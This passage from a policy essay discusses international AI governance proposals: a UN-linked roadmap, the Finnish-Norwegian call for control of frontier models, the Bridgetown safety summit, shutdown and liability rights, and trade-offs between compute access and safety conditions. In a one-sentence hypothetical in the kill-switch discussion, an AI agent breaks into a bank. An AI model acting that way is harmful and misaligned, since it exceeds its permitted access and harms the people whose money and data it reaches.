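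Camelli and de Mooij, of New York University's Center on International Cooperation, take a broader approach. Their plan is a Global AI Governance Roadmap with three pillars, which they call risks, rewards and rules, and two annexes under each:

- Risks: a common framework for evaluating frontier models, and a declaration on information integrity.
- Rewards: a framework for access to AI infrastructure, and guidelines for AI in public services.
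- Rules: a mechanism to make national regulations compatible, and a paper on how international bodies should divide the work.

The evaluation framework would include shared risk categories and basic transparency requirements. The access framework would connect regional centres, shared computing power, multilingual data and a voluntary fund. Governments would spend six months agreeing on the scope, a year exploring the details and another six months negotiating a text for the General Assembly.

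Camelli and de Mooij put risk and access into one package, which gives each side a reason to keep negotiating. A government that cares mostly about computing power would have to discuss evaluation, and one that cares mostly about dangerous models would have to discuss money. But their outline of the annexes does not make access depend on accepting evaluation, so governments could complete the easy annexes without completing the others. The fund would also be voluntary, an arrangement that left assistance less reliably funded than inspections under the nuclear bargain.

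The plan also needs a stronger forum than the Dialogue, for which it was written. Camelli and de Mooij describe the Dialogue as a non-negotiating format and note that the UN gave it no new money from its regular budget. The July meeting produced four general areas of agreement, well short of the six annexes they hoped governments would endorse in the scoping phase. The General Assembly would have to give the Dialogue a new mandate, or start separate negotiations, before governments could bargain over a text.

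### The Finnish-Norwegian call and the Bridgetown summit

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway published a statement that asked for more than any earlier declaration of its kind. The text on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks.
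2. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

Leaders and ministers from 20 countries signed at the launch, along with the president of the European Commission. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, but neither the United States nor China. By 20 November, 32 countries had signed.

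The third demand goes further than the UN's Advisory Body was willing to recommend in 2024, although a demand to "explore" does not commit anyone to building anything. The call also touches on access, with a request that governments not widen the gap between countries in who benefits from AI. The access it specifically requests is to scientific capacity and evaluation, which would not help a start-up in Nairobi that needs GPUs. Safety-minded governments have the most reason to fund this kind of sharing, because a country that can test models and report incidents makes others safer too.

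Barbados and the UN hosted the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown two months later, on 23 November. The organisers had expected about 150 participants, but Xinhua's Chinese-language report put attendance at more than 250, from governments, technology companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society. The United States planned to send a senior diplomat. The organisers also expected Chinese experts, and did not plan to negotiate a text. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, thought the summit had heeded the Finnish-Norwegian call.

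The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. According to Xinhua, participants also called for stronger institutions to respond to AI risks, support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, and shared regional pools of GPUs. The proposals therefore covered both access and safety, but nobody appears to have offered one on condition of the other.

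At the summit, Guterres proposed a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models and support for countries that need help applying these measures. He asked governments to develop it within a year, or by about November 2027. UN News described the request more cautiously as a call to "begin discussions".

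The proposal is deliberately modest in legal terms. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said that "it's not a treaty, it's not regulation", and that countries could use it to build their own safety systems. A one-year deadline is more realistic because no parliament would have to ratify anything. But this approach is hard to reconcile with the independent oversight that Guterres also wants, because an overseer can examine only what companies and governments choose to show it unless a rule requires them to disclose more. The timing is also awkward, because Guterres is about to leave office and only one more session of the Dialogue is scheduled.

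Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, argued that safety and inclusion can't be separated, because a country that can't understand or regulate AI systems can't protect its people. This directly addresses the split in the UN's consultations over whether capacity or safety should come first. A ministry that learns to test a health chatbot in its own language, for example, gains both. The argument is less convincing for computing power, which can make a country richer without improving safety.

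According to allAfrica, Mottley also agreed that a frontier company should have to pay if its AI agent broke into a Barbadian bank. She wanted a "kill switch" for emergencies and insisted that sellers accept a buyer's right to shut their models off. A government could enforce that right fairly easily for a service it buys. It could put it in the contract and block the connection itself if the company refused, although hospitals and tax offices would need a backup.

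The two demands deal with different dangers. A switch in Bridgetown would stop a faulty system that Barbados was using, but it wouldn't stop an agent running in California from attacking a Barbadian bank. Australia faced that situation with the Medicare breach, and no purchase contract would have helped. Compensation covers such cases better, if the victim discovers the attack and a court can make the company pay. A buyer's switch also doesn't protect against a supplier that withdraws its service, so a country needs the right to keep a system running as well as the right to turn it off.

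### Objections to the exchange

Critics of any access scheme can point out that sharing a powerful technology may spread the danger it is meant to reduce. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 after receiving civilian nuclear assistance, and the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann has argued from historical data that such assistance made countries more likely to pursue weapons. AI is harder than nuclear technology to restrict to one purpose, since a computing cluster used to train a crop-disease model can also be used to remove another model's safeguards.

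The risk depends on what countries share. Test results, trained staff and incident response pose little danger. Computing time on a monitored server is riskier, but the operator can check customers and close accounts. The weights of a highly capable model are the riskiest to share. An exchange could offer everything except those weights and give access to dangerous models only on their developers' servers.

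Attaching safety conditions to access can also be paternalistic. Rich countries developed frontier AI without consulting others, and some now want to set terms for everyone else's AI. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty caused lasting resentment because it lets five countries keep weapons that all other members must renounce, and those five have yet to disarm as promised. An AI agreement would deserve the same complaint if it required inspections of a small computing cluster in Kenya but exempted the huge ones in Virginia.

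Part of the answer is to base obligations on the size of a project, so that the heaviest duties fall on the largest developers, and to set only conditions that relate to what a country receives. A donor of GPUs can reasonably require the recipient to secure them and name an emergency contact, but not to support the donor's position on trade. Recipients could also monitor suppliers. Danish's proposal for indicators on access and benefit-sharing would show whether the promised computing time and technology had arrived. Many members of the nuclear treaty would have found a public record of broken promises useful. Some help should come without conditions. For example, if a country's weak cyber defences endanger its neighbours, they gain nothing by making it wait for help.

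Open weights also reduce the value of what suppliers can offer. A government that can download a good model for free has little reason to accept inspections in return for a slightly better one. Falling prices have the same effect, because a country could refuse the deal, wait two years and buy the same ability for far less. Gomes cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

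The offer would keep its value longer if it consisted of things that countries can't download, such as dependable computing time, engineers, early access to tools that find security flaws, and prompt warnings about incidents. Gomes notes that prices have fallen much further for running models than for training them, so help with training in local languages should also remain attractive. Weaker bargaining power for suppliers also has a benefit, because a poor country can walk away from unreasonable conditions, which is some protection against the paternalism that critics fear.

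The suppliers may refuse such an exchange. The United States has said that it won't cede authority over AI to international bodies, and it already offers access on its own terms to countries it chooses. Even its partners can't be certain of that access. According to Tanner and colleagues, many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance about American frontier models after the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. China can attract partners with free models without opening its laboratories to anyone. Companies also have reasons to resist conditions that slow their sales. At Bridgetown, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, acknowledged that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but argued that it needed to spread faster in the Global South, where Microsoft sells it.

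Other countries could supply much of the access without agreement from the United States or China. Epoch AI estimates that about 18% of the computing power added since 2022 is outside those two countries. That is far too little to match the frontier, but a shared pool of 35,000 GPUs would need only a small part of it. The EU, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates could lend computing time and testers to poorer countries that signed up to common incident reporting. American chipmakers and cloud companies would still supply much of the equipment, so the US government could obstruct the plan through export controls.

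Monitoring is much harder to organise without the United States and China, since no coalition can inspect a laboratory in San Francisco or Hangzhou against its government's wishes. But governments can still set conditions on what they buy. The 32 countries behind the Finnish-Norwegian call include several markets that the leading developers would not want to lose. Together, they could require any company that sells advanced models to their governments to accept independent testing, publish test results for these countries' languages and warn affected countries promptly about incidents. Kenya would then receive the same warning as Germany, which it would be unlikely to get by bargaining alone.
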